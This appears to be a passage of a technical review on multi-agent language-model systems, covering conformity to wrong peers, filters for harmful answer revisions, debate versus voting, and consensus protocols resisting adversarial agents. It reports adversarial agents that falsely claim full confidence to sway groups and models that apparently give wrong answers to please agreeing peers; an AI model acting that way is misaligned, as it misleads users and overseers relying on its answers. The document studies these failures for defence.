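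Reasoning worked much better on HotpotQA when the researchers inserted the conflict themselves. The rate fell from 45% to 9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 15% to 1% for Kimi K2.6. Natural errors may be harder for a language model to reject because another model has already produced them as plausible answers. Like tests with planted bugs in code, tests with artificial errors could overstate how well reasoning protects agents.

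### Is it the label, the timing or the content?

Attributing a wrong message to "a teammate" had little effect in a test by Gong and colleagues, who presented identical wrong messages with different labels. On 64 HotpotQA questions that GPT-4o-mini could solve, it switched to a wrong answer 17 times when the message came from "a teammate", 16 times when it came from "an unverified tool", and 18 times when it had no source. Telling the model that the evidence took precedence over the draft made almost no difference (16 times). With the same prompt and no message, it switched once.

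The order of events didn't explain the result either, since receivers that answered from the evidence before seeing the message were no better protected. A second attempt didn't cause the damage by itself. In one test, GPT-4o-mini reviewed its answers with either the peer's message or a placeholder. Among the questions the peer got wrong, the model answered 34 correctly only with the placeholder and five correctly only with the message.

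Labels did matter in a different experiment. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open models the answers of seven peers who had all made the same mistake. The models switched to the peers' answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6% when they belonged to another. Even meaningless group labels had an effect, as a model assigned to "Group Blue" followed a wrong "Group Green" only 4.2% of the time.

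The two findings may be compatible. Soffer and colleagues gave their models bare answers, so the models had little to go on besides a label, whereas the messages in the handoff experiment contained several sentences of argument. The labels also differed, since "unverified tool" doesn't put the source in a rival group. The resistance to outsiders isn't evidence of better judgement, because a model that discounts an answer over a colour label hasn't checked it and would presumably discount a right answer too.

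### When several peers agree

Consensus protocols usually show an agent more than one peer's answer. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that models were more likely to follow a majority when they were unsure of their own answer. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) found that larger majorities generally had more influence.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open models of 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered alone, then again after reading what scripted peers had said. The table shows how often it replaced a right answer with the peers' wrong one. Unlike MMLU and GPQA, SimpleQA asks for short facts without offering options.

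| What the peers say | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer gives a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A majority is wrong, one peer is right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four peers give the same wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| The four say they are certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| The four give a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Some of the right answers that models gave up were lucky guesses, which a model has little reason to defend, so Hussain and Nielbo looked separately at right answers that models had kept when faced with one wrong peer. When faced with four wrong peers, the models still abandoned 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. Models that knew more about a subject changed their answers less often, but larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones. The models were least resistant on isolated facts such as dates and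 numbers, which they could do little to check.

Claiming certainty made the peers less persuasive, which is mildly reassuring for protocols that pass confidence between agents as text, but not for those that select the answer with the highest confidence score, as CP-WBFT does. Giving a reason made the peers slightly more persuasive. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found that reasons had a larger effect with a single peer. GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer 64.4% of the time when it saw only the answer, 78.2% with an invalid or uninformative argument, and 87.0% with a wrong argument written for the question. These rates are too high to generalise because the researchers chose cases in which the model was likely to give way. But the differences between them suggest that asking agents to explain their answers, which should help peers find mistakes, also makes the mistakes more convincing.

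An agent is also more likely to adopt a peer's error if it already considered that answer likely. *Herd Behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025) paired GPT-4o-mini with one simulated peer, whose answer was chosen using the probabilities GPT-4o-mini had given each option. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer 48% of the time when the peer gave the option it had ranked second, and 29% when the peer gave the option it had ranked last. Agents that share a model or training data probably assign high probability to the same wrong answers, so they may be especially bad at stopping each other's errors.

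### Following the right peers and the wrong ones

Frequent switching is only bad if an agent switches to wrong answers as readily as to right ones. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested both kinds of switch with four small open models and seven sets of questions. Each model answered, read one-line answers from six simulated peers, and answered again.

| Model | Right answers lost when all six peers are wrong | Wrong answers corrected when all six peers are right |
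|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |
| All four | 62.9% | 51.5% |

A model that could tell right answers from wrong ones would have a low figure in the first column and a high one in the second, but none of the four does. Qwen2.5 7B followed its peers almost regardless of whether they were right, and Gemma 2 9B mostly ignored them.

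Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. Their baseline is a mixed group in which three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. From that baseline, six wrong peers raised the rate of harmful revisions from 15.6% to 62.9%, while six right peers raised the rate of beneficial revisions from 32.7% to 51.5%. This baseline exaggerates the contrast because the right answer already had the most support in the mixed group. Questions that a model first gets wrong are also likely to be harder. The final rates, 62.9% and 51.5%, suggest a smaller imbalance.

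Wrong peers also affected agents that were already wrong. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, 56.8% of initially wrong answers changed to that one. These changes make the group look closer to consensus without making those agents more accurate. Reasoning and reflection reduced harmful revisions but also reduced beneficial ones, a limit that also appears throughout Hussain and Nielbo's results.

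Larger commercial models can be just as vulnerable. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) ran 22,500 trials in which a model had to find an ID by following three linked facts through a log full of distractions. Every prompt included a wrong ID as a preliminary guess, and some added that two or more named AI reviewers had already agreed on it.

In trials whose background text came from software issues, GPT-5.4 was right every time without reviewers and 23% of the time with two reviewers in agreement. In trials whose background text came from a benchmark for general assistants, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 97% to 59%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the wrong ID once in 7,500 trials. More reviewers didn't necessarily do more harm, as GPT-5.4 was right 37% of the time with five. The reviewers were only described in a sentence in the prompt and gave no arguments,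 so live agents might be more or less persuasive.

Shehata and Li also scored how much of the necessary evidence each model cited in its reasoning. In the software trials with two reviewers, GPT-5.4 averaged 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, which seems high for a model that was usually wrong. They infer that it often worked out the right ID and then reported the wrong one to please the group. The mismatch between evidence and answer fits the cases in which DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 cited evidence against their own answers, but the motive is speculation. A model can also cite the right facts without drawing the right conclusion from them. The measure fails when a model doesn't write down its reasoning. With the general-assistant texts, GPT-5.4 cited almost nothing even in the trials without reviewers, where it was always right.

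### What agents gain from messages

An agent that ignored its peers would avoid all these errors, but it would also lose their help. On the four benchmarks other than DROP, the receivers in the handoff experiment failed to solve 966 cases alone, and the message led them to the right answer in 202 of these (21%). They could solve 2,184 cases alone, and the message led them to a wrong answer in 274 of these (13%). The message therefore corrected a larger share of wrong answers than it did harm to right ones, but it reduced the total number of right answers because the receivers could already solve most cases alone.

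Whether a peer's messages help depends on how the receiver compares with that peer. On DROP, messages from GPT-4o-mini raised another GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 63.6% to 86.8% but lowered Qwen3.6-plus's from 94.2% to 92.5%. Messages from better peers are also more useful. On LBMusique, messages from GPT-5.4 raised accuracy by 29 percentage points, even though the receiver had its own evidence.

Being open to influence can help a whole group as well. Cho and colleagues had five agents answer hard exam questions, read each other's answers and revise. With ordinary messages, all five agreed on the right answer 18% of the time. This rose to 29% when the messages gave reasons, listed disagreeing peers first and described the peers as having graduate degrees. Agents also changed their answers more often with these messages. But the reasons may account for much of the increase, since agents that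 reasoned step by step without seeing any peers reached 23%. Telling agents to "be stubborn" had no measurable effect on how often they changed their answers to these questions.

A message with a wrong answer can still contain useful information. On LBMusique, the 87 messages in which Kimi K2.6 gave a wrong answer raised the receiver's accuracy by 10.5 points on average. They lowered it by 22.8 points on the 18 questions the receiver could solve alone and raised it by 19.1 points on the other 69. In most cases where a wrong message helped, the correct answer appeared in Kimi's reasoning, and the receiver apparently found it there.

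Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong but Useful*, looked for this effect in individual messages. Five agents each sent a solution to another copy of the same model, which combined them into a final answer. The researchers then removed one message at a time and reran the final step. On a question about rolling metal, all five agents were wrong. One of them gave a formula that works out to the correct 7.00 mm, but stated 1.73 mm as its answer. With all five messages, the final answer was right in 13 of 40 runs, and without that agent's message it was right in none of 20. Removing a different agent's message instead made the final answer right in 19 of 20 runs.

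Wrong answers that help the agent receiving them are hard to count. Yang and colleagues picked 73 wrong-answer messages that had seemed to help Gemma 4 31B, and new runs confirmed 34 of them. They estimate that at most about 21 would have been confirmed by chance. However, the result depended partly on one benchmark and was weaker for a second model, gpt-oss-120b. They also found no practical way to predict which wrong messages would help.

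### When is it worth deleting a suspicious message?

If agents can't be relied on to ignore wrong messages, a system could try to delete those messages before the agents read them. Gong and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to read each message with the receiver's evidence and flag it if its conclusion was probably wrong. When a message was flagged, the receiver, GPT-4o-mini, answered the question without it.

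Deleting a wrong message gains some accuracy on average, and deleting a right one loses some. If a share p of the flagged messages is wrong (the detector's precision), the average effect of deleting a flagged message is

p × gain − (1 − p) × loss

Setting this to zero gives the precision at which deletion breaks even:

p = loss ÷ (gain + loss)

On BIRD, deleting a wrong message gained 10.9 percentage points and deleting a right one lost 20.7, so deletion breaks even when 20.7 ÷ (10.9 + 20.7), or about 66%, of the deleted messages are wrong. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the gain was 1.7 points and the loss 25.4, which raises the break-even share to 25.4 ÷ (1.7 + 25.4), or about 94%.

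| | BIRD | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that were wrong | 92 of 150 | 16 of 120 |
| Messages flagged | 61 | 20 |
| Flagged messages that were wrong (precision) | 56 (91.8%) | 7 (35.0%) |
| Wrong messages that were flagged (recall) | 60.9% | 43.8% |
| Break-even precision | 66% | 94% |
| Accuracy before and after deletion | 40.0% → 46.0% | 74.2% → 73.0% |

Accuracy moved in the direction the formula predicts on both datasets. On BIRD, where the detector was well above the break-even point, accuracy rose by 6.0 points, compared with a predicted 3.4. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where the detector was far below that point, accuracy fell by 1.2 points, compared with a predicted 2.7. Both results were better than predicted. The formula treats flagged messages as typical, but the detector may have flagged wrong messages that were unusually harmful or right ones that the receiver didn't need.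 With only 120 questions, the 1.2-point fall could also be chance.

The detector was much less precise on 2WikiMultihopQA than on BIRD, mainly because few 2WikiMultihopQA messages were wrong. It flagged a similar share of right messages on both benchmarks, 5 of 58 (9%) on BIRD and 13 of 104 (13%) on 2WikiMultihopQA. But on 2WikiMultihopQA, those 13 false alarms outnumbered the seven wrong messages it caught.

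A higher error rate alone wouldn't have made deletion worthwhile there. If 61% of the messages had been wrong, as on BIRD, the same recall and false alarm rate would have given a precision of about 85%, still short of 94%. The rest of the difference comes from the receiver. GPT-4o-mini could rarely answer the 2WikiMultihopQA questions that its peer had got wrong, so deleting a wrong message gained it almost nothing. It also depended heavily on the right messages, scoring 52.4% without messages and 74.1% with them. A weak agent therefore needs its peers' help the most and has the most to lose when a detector wrongly flags their messages.

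## Can an agent tell a good change of mind from a bad one?

Deleting suspicious messages before an agent reads them removes useful ones too. A system could instead let the agent read everything, then check each change of answer and cancel the harmful ones. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, argues that such a filter can tell harmful changes from beneficial ones no better than the agent can tell whether its first answer was right.

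### One set of cases under two names

The argument covers only revisions, meaning the questions on which an agent changes its answer after hearing from peers. Hu's proposition is that, on those questions, the best score for picking out harmful revisions has the same AUROC as the best score for telling whether the first answer was right, if both scores use the same information. The proof takes two steps:

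1. On a question with one right answer, a change away from the right answer is always harmful, and a change away from a wrong answer never is.
2. "Harmful revision" and "right first answer" therefore pick out the same cases, so any score has the same AUROC for both.

In one of Hu's runs, Qwen2.5 7B was asked why an ice cube melts in someone's hand. It correctly answered that heat moves from the hand to the ice. Three peers all chose the reverse, and the model switched to their answer. To cancel that change, a filter would have to solve the original question itself by working out that heat flows from warm things to cold ones.

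Hu counts every change away from a wrong answer as beneficial, but some of these changes lead to another wrong answer. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, five GPT-4o agents produced 960 cases in which an agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone but switched after seeing its peers' answers. In 316 of these, the agent switched from one wrong answer to another. Cancelling such a switch doesn't lower accuracy, so a filter's AUROC doesn't translate directly into accuracy.

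The proposition is almost a definition, as Hu acknowledges, and it doesn't limit how good a filter could be. It also doesn't require the agent to have known it was right before hearing from its peers. If a peer sends a proof that the agent's first answer was wrong, an agent that can follow the proof learns something about its own correctness, and a filter could use that information. Experiments are needed to measure how much agents know about their own correctness in practice.

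### What the models knew

In Hu's experiment, models answered a multiple-choice question, read a summary of peers' answers such as "3 chose (B)", and answered again. The peers always disagreed with the model and gave no reasons, though some summaries included the peers' average confidence. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions.

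Across six model families, the best available signal of whether the first answer was right had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.89. *One Axis, No Brake* gives separate figures for four of them:

| Model | ARC: was the first answer right? | ARC: was the revision harmful? | TruthfulQA: was the first answer right? | TruthfulQA: was the revision harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
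| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

The two AUROCs for each set of questions can differ because the first covers all questions and the second covers only those on which the model changed its answer. The proposition guarantees that they are equal only when both cover the same revisions. In seven of the eight comparisons, the filter did no better than the model's general ability to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. The exception, Gemma 2 on ARC, rests on only 35 revisions, compared with 53 to 143 for the others, and could be due to chance.

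Larger models weren't clearly better. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had an AUROC of 0.78, while the 72-billion-parameter version had 0.81 on ARC and 0.67 on TruthfulQA. Hu reports a figure near chance for the 1.5-billion-parameter version, but another table in the paper lists 0.72 and 0.73. Small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored between 0.64 and 0.73. For mathematics problems without answer options, two models scored 0.85 and 0.69 on GSM8K, and 0.58 and 0.62 on the harder MATH.

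These figures are far from perfect, but a filter with an AUROC of 0.89 could still be useful. If its scores for harmful and beneficial revisions follow bell curves of equal width, as Hu assumes in a later calculation, it can cancel 81% of harmful revisions while also canceling 19% of beneficial ones. A filter with an AUROC of 0.64 would cancel 60% of harmful revisions and 40% of beneficial ones.

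As with deleting messages, filtering revisions helps only if harmful ones are common enough. In one of Hu's tests, Qwen2.5 7B made 333 harmful revisions and 119 others, so the better filter would cancel about 269 harmful ones and 23 others. Harmful revisions were much rarer in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), where Llama 3.1 8B revised its GSM8K answers without peers. It corrected 381 answers and changed 44 correct ones to wrong ones, which was 19% of those it had first got right. The same filter would prevent about 36 of those 44 errors but cancel about 74 of the corrections.

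### Filters and steering

Hu tried several ways to build a better filter. A confidence threshold set to catch about 95% of harmful revisions also blocked most beneficial ones. A hidden-state probe that used the change in activations after the model was shown its peers' answers reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.83, about the same as for predicting whether the model's own answer was correct. Combining stated confidence with two measures based on token probabilities did slightly worse on average than the best of the three alone. Repeated sampling reached at most 0.71, and raising the number of samples from 6 to 24 barely helped. A classifier given the model's written reasons for changing its answer scored 0.46, no better than guessing.

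The last approach was steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations while it runs. Hu used the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers, since adding it might make a model trust its own right answers more. At moderate strengths, steering Llama 3.1 8B changed the rates of harmful and beneficial revisions by amounts that were always within 0.8 percentage points of each other. Hu concludes that steering affects how often a model revises but not which revisions it makes.

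The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. At those strengths, steering changed neither of Llama's rates by more than 1.3 points, so the two moved together mainly because steering had little effect on either. Stronger steering reduced Qwen2.5 3B's rate of harmful revisions by 63 points and its rate of beneficial ones by 30. Hu dismisses this result because the model lost many beneficial revisions, but a filter can raise accuracy without keeping all of them. The better objection is that the effect was inconsistent, since the same setting led Qwen2.5 32B to make harmful revisions more often and beneficial ones less often.

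### Groups that start wrong

Hu then had groups of 6 to 24 agents answer a question and revise over three rounds. Groups that started mostly right usually stayed right, and groups that started mostly wrong usually agreed on a wrong answer. On TruthfulQA, the final consensus was right in 71% to 100% of cases, depending on the run, when the group started mostly right, and in 0% to 32% when it started mostly wrong. On ARC, the ranges were 94% to 100% and 0% to 36%.

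A simple model predicts where the outcome flips. Suppose a share p of the agents is right, and a share μ of the wrong agents has chosen the same wrong answer. Let r be the average confidence of wrong agents divided by that of right ones. If every agent adopts the answer with the most confidence behind it, the right answer wins when

p > μ × r × (1 − p)

The crossover is therefore

p* = μr ÷ (1 + μr)

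Hu measured averages of about 0.61 for μ and 0.95 for r, which put the crossover at about 37%. For the four models separately, it ranged from 35.7% to 39.1%, close to where the real groups flipped. The crossover is below half because wrong agents split their support among different answers. When 40% of agents are right, about 37% (0.61 × 60%) share the most popular wrong answer, so the right answer is ahead.

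A vote before the discussion would flip at almost the same point, so the discussion turns few winning positions into losing ones. But it removes the disagreement that a user might have taken as a warning. Unanimity after several rounds is weak evidence that the answer is right.

Hu also calculated how good a filter would have to be to prevent this in groups where wrong agents outnumber right ones by at least four to one. Without a filter, all of these groups end up agreeing on a wrong answer. If every agent has a filter, 98% of the groups still do at an AUROC of 0.64 and 41% at 0.89, and the share drops to 5% or less only at about 0.96. Hu describes the measured range as leaving the problem largely intact, which is fair at the bottom of the range but not at the top, where the filter would keep more than half of these groups from agreeing on a wrong answer.

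Results were similar for groups of 6 to 24 agents. Groups that mixed three models scored 60% to 66% on TruthfulQA, while their best member alone scored 71% to 77%. When a minority of agents started with the right answer, the group overruled them in 71% to 100% of cases, though each run had only 5 to 21 such cases. Showing the agents one another's confidence made no difference.

The minority in a debate is right often enough to affect accuracy. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) reports a debate among three models from different companies in which a majority vote was right on 74.3% of questions. Adopting the minority's answer whenever it was correct would have raised this to 84.3%.

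### When peers give reasons

Hu's agents were told to reply without reasoning and saw only vote counts, so they could learn that they were outnumbered but not why. Most of the models were small, all were open, and nearly all the tasks were multiple choice. A stronger agent might do better with an argument it can check.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* tested part of this by giving GPT-4o agents either their peers' answers alone or those answers with full reasoning. The table shows how often agents switched to a peer's answer, adjusted for how many peers had backed the agent's first answer. The second column covers only agents that had at least one correct peer.

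| What peers sent | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 24.4% | 33.1% |
| Answers with reasoning | 32.1% | 40.4% |

Reasoning raised both rates by seven to eight points. The agents became easier to persuade but no better at telling when they should be. Hu found the same pattern without arguments.

Reading peers' reasoning didn't improve the group's answer either. Over 4,900 questions, a majority vote was right 76.2% of the time at first and 77.4% after the agents reconsidered without any contact. It was also right 77.4% of the time when they read their peers' full reasoning, which used 57% more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning corrected the vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on 107 others.

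The researchers also had trouble predicting which changes would be harmful. Using information available before the exchange, they predicted which agents would adopt a peer's answer with an AUROC of 0.804, but the AUROC for harmful adoptions was only 0.661. They also prompted the 20% of agents most likely to switch, telling them to be more independent. This reduced both harmful and beneficial changes and had no detectable effect on accuracy.

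DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model, showed some ability to judge reasons. When a single peer asserted a wrong answer, it adopted that answer 23.8% of the time. The rate fell to 11.8% when the peer added reasoning that didn't address the question, whereas the same addition made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer. But a plausible wrong argument raised DeepSeek's rate to 37.2%. The model may be able to dismiss irrelevant reasoning more easily than a plausible argument that is wrong.

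### Debate or a vote

If agents can't tell good revisions from bad ones, several rounds of debate should do no better than a vote on the first answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (*Debate or Vote*, 2025) compared the two using five agents on seven question sets. With Qwen2.5 7B, a single agent averaged 72.1% accuracy, the best of nine kinds of debate averaged 73.8%, and a majority vote without debate averaged 76.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

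Much of this gap comes from arithmetic, where Qwen's vote was right 99% of the time, compared with 76% after the debate with the best overall average. On the other six sets, that debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. Llama's vote stayed about two points ahead even without arithmetic. Voting therefore matched or beat debate on average, but it wasn't far ahead on most tasks.

Choi and colleagues explain the results with a model in which each agent keeps a count for every possible answer. The chance that the agent gives an answer is that answer's share of the total. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's count for each response it reads that gives that answer, including its own.

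Suppose an agent has six counts for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. It then reads five answers from agents with the same beliefs. On average, three are right and two are wrong, which brings its counts to nine and six, still 60%. If four are right, its belief in the right answer rises to 10/15, or 67%. If only two are right, it falls to 8/15, or 53%. These rises and falls cancel out on average.

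Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its present value, if that belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. This condition holds among identical agents in a complete graph. In their experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round.

The model assumes that agents can't judge arguments, so the proof doesn't show that they can't. Each answer adds one count, whether the argument for it is sound or poor. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this model with another theory, in which a response that fits the truth well makes right answers more likely in the next round. The two theories reach opposite conclusions because they make different assumptions about how agents respond to one another.

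If 60% of agents start with the right answer, Hu's model of groups predicts that all of them will end up with it, while the martingale model predicts that 60% will on average. Flat average accuracy across questions doesn't show which model is right, since groups could improve on easy questions and get worse on hard ones.

Choi and colleagues also simulated a perfect filter by using the answer key to stop agents from abandoning a right answer. After five rounds with Qwen2.5 7B, this raised average accuracy from 70.8% to 82.9%, six points above a simple vote. The rule also protects lucky guesses, which no agent could recognise as right. A practical substitute, in which agents keep any answer that matches the majority, reached 75.2%, below the vote.

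### Debates that helped

Agents can learn to get more from a debate. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the martingale model for an agent's own assessment of the arguments. Suppose this assessment adds five counts in the example above. If it only reflects the agent's existing belief, three of the five go to the right answer and the belief stays at 60%. If four go to the right answer, the agent expects 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 of its 20 counts to support that answer, and its belief rises to 65%.

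To improve this assessment, they showed a model pairs of its own solutions to mathematics problems, often with conflicting answers, and rewarded it for reaching the right one. They compared it with a version of Qwen3 8B trained only to solve problems alone. That version averaged 54.2% by majority vote and 53.6% after one round of debate, while the version also trained for debate rose from 56.7% to 61.6%. Nearly all of the gain came from three competition sets of 30 to 40 problems each. On a set of 500 problems, debate added only 0.2 points. The main results don't include a test in which agents reconsider without peers, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from a second attempt.

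In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to state calibrated confidence and to use their peers' confidence when revising. They also picked each group's five starting answers from ten candidates to make the answers more varied. For two small models, the combination beat a majority vote by 0.2 to 7.1 points on every question set they report. The vote appears to have used models without this training, so part of the gain may come from the training alone.

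They also ran ordinary debates and debates between trained agents, starting both from the same answers. The trained agents corrected more wrong answers and kept more of their right ones, a selective improvement that Hu couldn't produce by filtering or steering. This result is consistent with the proposition because the training rewarded agents for knowing when they were right.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports smaller gains without any training. Two different models debated whether a response by GPT-4 contained an error, and a judge decided. The debaters had to support their claims with quotations, which the system checked against the source. The researchers asked each debater to supply evidence the other had missed, rather than try to win or agree.

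Over ten runs, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B together scored 83.5 on F2, which combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight. The better of the two scored 81.0 alone. The pair scored 82.1 when they sought consensus and 62.1 when they competed to persuade the judge. Swapping their roles gave similar results.

With a weaker partner, Mistral Small, the checked debate scored 1.5 points below GPT-4o-mini alone but 2.5 points above Llama alone. The system could confirm that a quotation was genuine, but the judge still had to decide whether it supported the claim.

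## Can agents filter out faulty peers by scoring them?

In CP-WBFT, agents follow whichever neighbour claims the most confidence, so a single agent that overstates its confidence can mislead the group. Lee and colleagues propose Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), a protocol in which agents ignore self-reported confidence and score every answer they receive themselves. An adversarial agent can then no longer raise its score by claiming more confidence, but the group now depends on how well each agent judges its peers' answers, which varies widely between models and tasks.

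### One round of Self-Anchored Consensus

Each agent first answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1. It then repeats these steps for a fixed number of rounds, six in the experiments:

1. **Broadcast.** The agent sends its current answer to its neighbours, the agents it has a direct link to.
2. **Score.** It scores each neighbour's answer with the same prompt it used for its own. The prompt tells the model to solve the problem independently, evaluate the proposed answer and return a number, where 0 means clearly incorrect, 0.5 uncertain and 1 clearly correct.
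3. **Filter.** It finds the neighbours that scored below its own answer and discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. The designer chooses F as the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that an agent should have to withstand. Byzantine here covers both faulty and adversarial agents.
4. **Revise.** It reads the remaining answers, sorted by score, and answers again. The prompt tells it to prefer answers with higher scores but to keep its own if it believes that is correct. It then scores its new answer.

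Suppose seven agents are fully connected, F is 3 and the right answer is 42. Agents 1 to 4 have the right answer, agents 5 and 6 have made mistakes, and agent 7 is adversarial. The scores are invented.

| Answer | Sent by | Agent 1's score | Agent 5's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | Agents 1 to 4 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 48 | Agent 5 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 36 | Agent 6 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 17 | Agent 7 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

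Agent 1 discards three answers because it scores them below its own 0.80. It then reads only the answers from agents 2, 3 and 4, which are all 42, and keeps its own answer. Agent 7 may claim to be certain of 17, but the other agents ignore that claim.

Agent 5 is wrong and overconfident. All six of its neighbours score below its own 0.90, so it discards 17, 36 and one of the four 42s. It still reads three correct answers, but each scores only 0.40, so it will probably keep its own answer, 48. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty agent that is too sure of itself can discard correct answers and stay wrong. The problem is worse in a sparser network, where agent 5 might have only four neighbours and read just one answer after filtering.

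The scoring prompt may also elicit less reasoning than it appears to. It instructs the model to solve the problem step by step but to reply with a single number, and the software takes the first number in the reply as the score. A model that can't reason privately before replying can't follow both instructions. If it writes out its working anyway, the software could take a number from the first line as the score.

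When agents revise an answer to a mathematics problem, they are also prompted to give only the answer, so after the first round they have little or no working from their peers to check. The score an agent gives a peer then mostly reflects whether it would have given the same answer, which makes shared mistakes hard to catch.

The scoring protocol also requires many model calls. Each agent answers once at the start, then scores and revises in every round, so n agents make n(1 + 2T) calls over T rounds. With seven agents and six rounds, that is 91 calls per question, compared with seven for a simple vote.

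### What the network guarantees

If agents discard some of their neighbours' values, the group could split into subgroups that ignore each other. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) describes how this can happen even in a densely connected network. Its example has two fully connected groups in which each agent also has one neighbour in the other group. All agents in the first group start with the same number, and all agents in the second start with a different one. If every agent ignores the highest and lowest number among its neighbours, it always ignores the number from the other group, so the two groups never agree even though every agent is honest.

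Graph robustness measures how well a network avoids such stalemates. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of its agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. A network of seven fully connected agents is 4-robust, because the smaller of any two separate groups has at most three members, each with at least four neighbours outside the group.

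Lee and colleagues require (F+1)-robustness, which for F = 3 means a 4-robust network, and derive two properties from it. The first is that an agent never keeps an answer that it scored below every reliable agent's answer. If a reliable agent kept such an answer, it would have to have discarded F others that scored no higher. Those would all have come from Byzantine agents, since every reliable agent's answer scored higher. Counting the source of the kept answer, the agent would have F + 1 Byzantine neighbours, one more than the assumption allows.

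This guarantee applies to answers' scores, not their correctness. If an agent scores one reliable peer's correct answer at only 0.20, a wrong answer scored at 0.30 can pass the filter without violating the guarantee. The guarantee keeps out wrong answers only if the scoring function reliably scores them lower than correct ones.

The second property is that even after every agent has discarded up to F neighbours, at least one agent's answer can still reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries. This property doesn't determine which agent that is. Lee and colleagues conclude that the reliable agents stay connected to one another, but this follows only if the agents discard their Byzantine neighbours. If they discard honest ones by mistake, an adversary may be the only remaining link between reliable agents.

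Classical consensus theory requires a more robust network to rule this out. In its standard algorithm, each agent drops its neighbours' F highest and F lowest numbers, as in Anand and Pappas's filter, and averages the rest. The 2012 paper states that honest agents then reach agreement if the network is (2F+1)-robust, and *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) gives the same condition for Byzantine agents. *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* (2011) proves that 2F-robustness is not enough in general. It also proves that (F+1)-robustness is necessary, but not that it is sufficient.

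Seven fully connected agents are 4-robust, which satisfies the classical condition only for F = 1. F = 3 would require a 7-robust network, which takes at least 13 fully connected agents. The two theories aren't directly comparable, because the classical algorithm averages numbers and doesn't define a correct answer. But SAC's weaker condition also guarantees less, since it doesn't ensure that the agents will agree.

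### When one agent lies about its confidence

Lee and colleagues compared SAC with CP-WBFT in groups of seven: four honest agents running a strong model, two honest agents running a weak one, and one adversary that always reported a confidence of 1. On HMMT-25, which like AIME 2025 consists of competition mathematics problems, the group instead had four strong agents and three adversaries. The table shows the accuracy of individual agents before and after six rounds in a complete graph.

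| Test | Strong and weak models | Strong agents, CP-WBFT | Strong agents, SAC | Weak agents, CP-WBFT | Weak agents, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (100 problems) | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-turbo | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% | 23% → 49% | 26% → 34% |
| Commonsense (30 questions) | GPT-5, GPT-4o | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% | 72% → 17% | 77% → 80% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3 4B, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% | 44% → 47% | 42% → 55% |
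| Five commonsense sets | Qwen3 4B, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 53% → 38% | 53% → 56% | 50% → 37% | 50% → 50% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3 4B Thinking, Qwen3 4B | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% | 62% → 0% | 67% → 72% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6-sol, no weak agents | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% | – | – |

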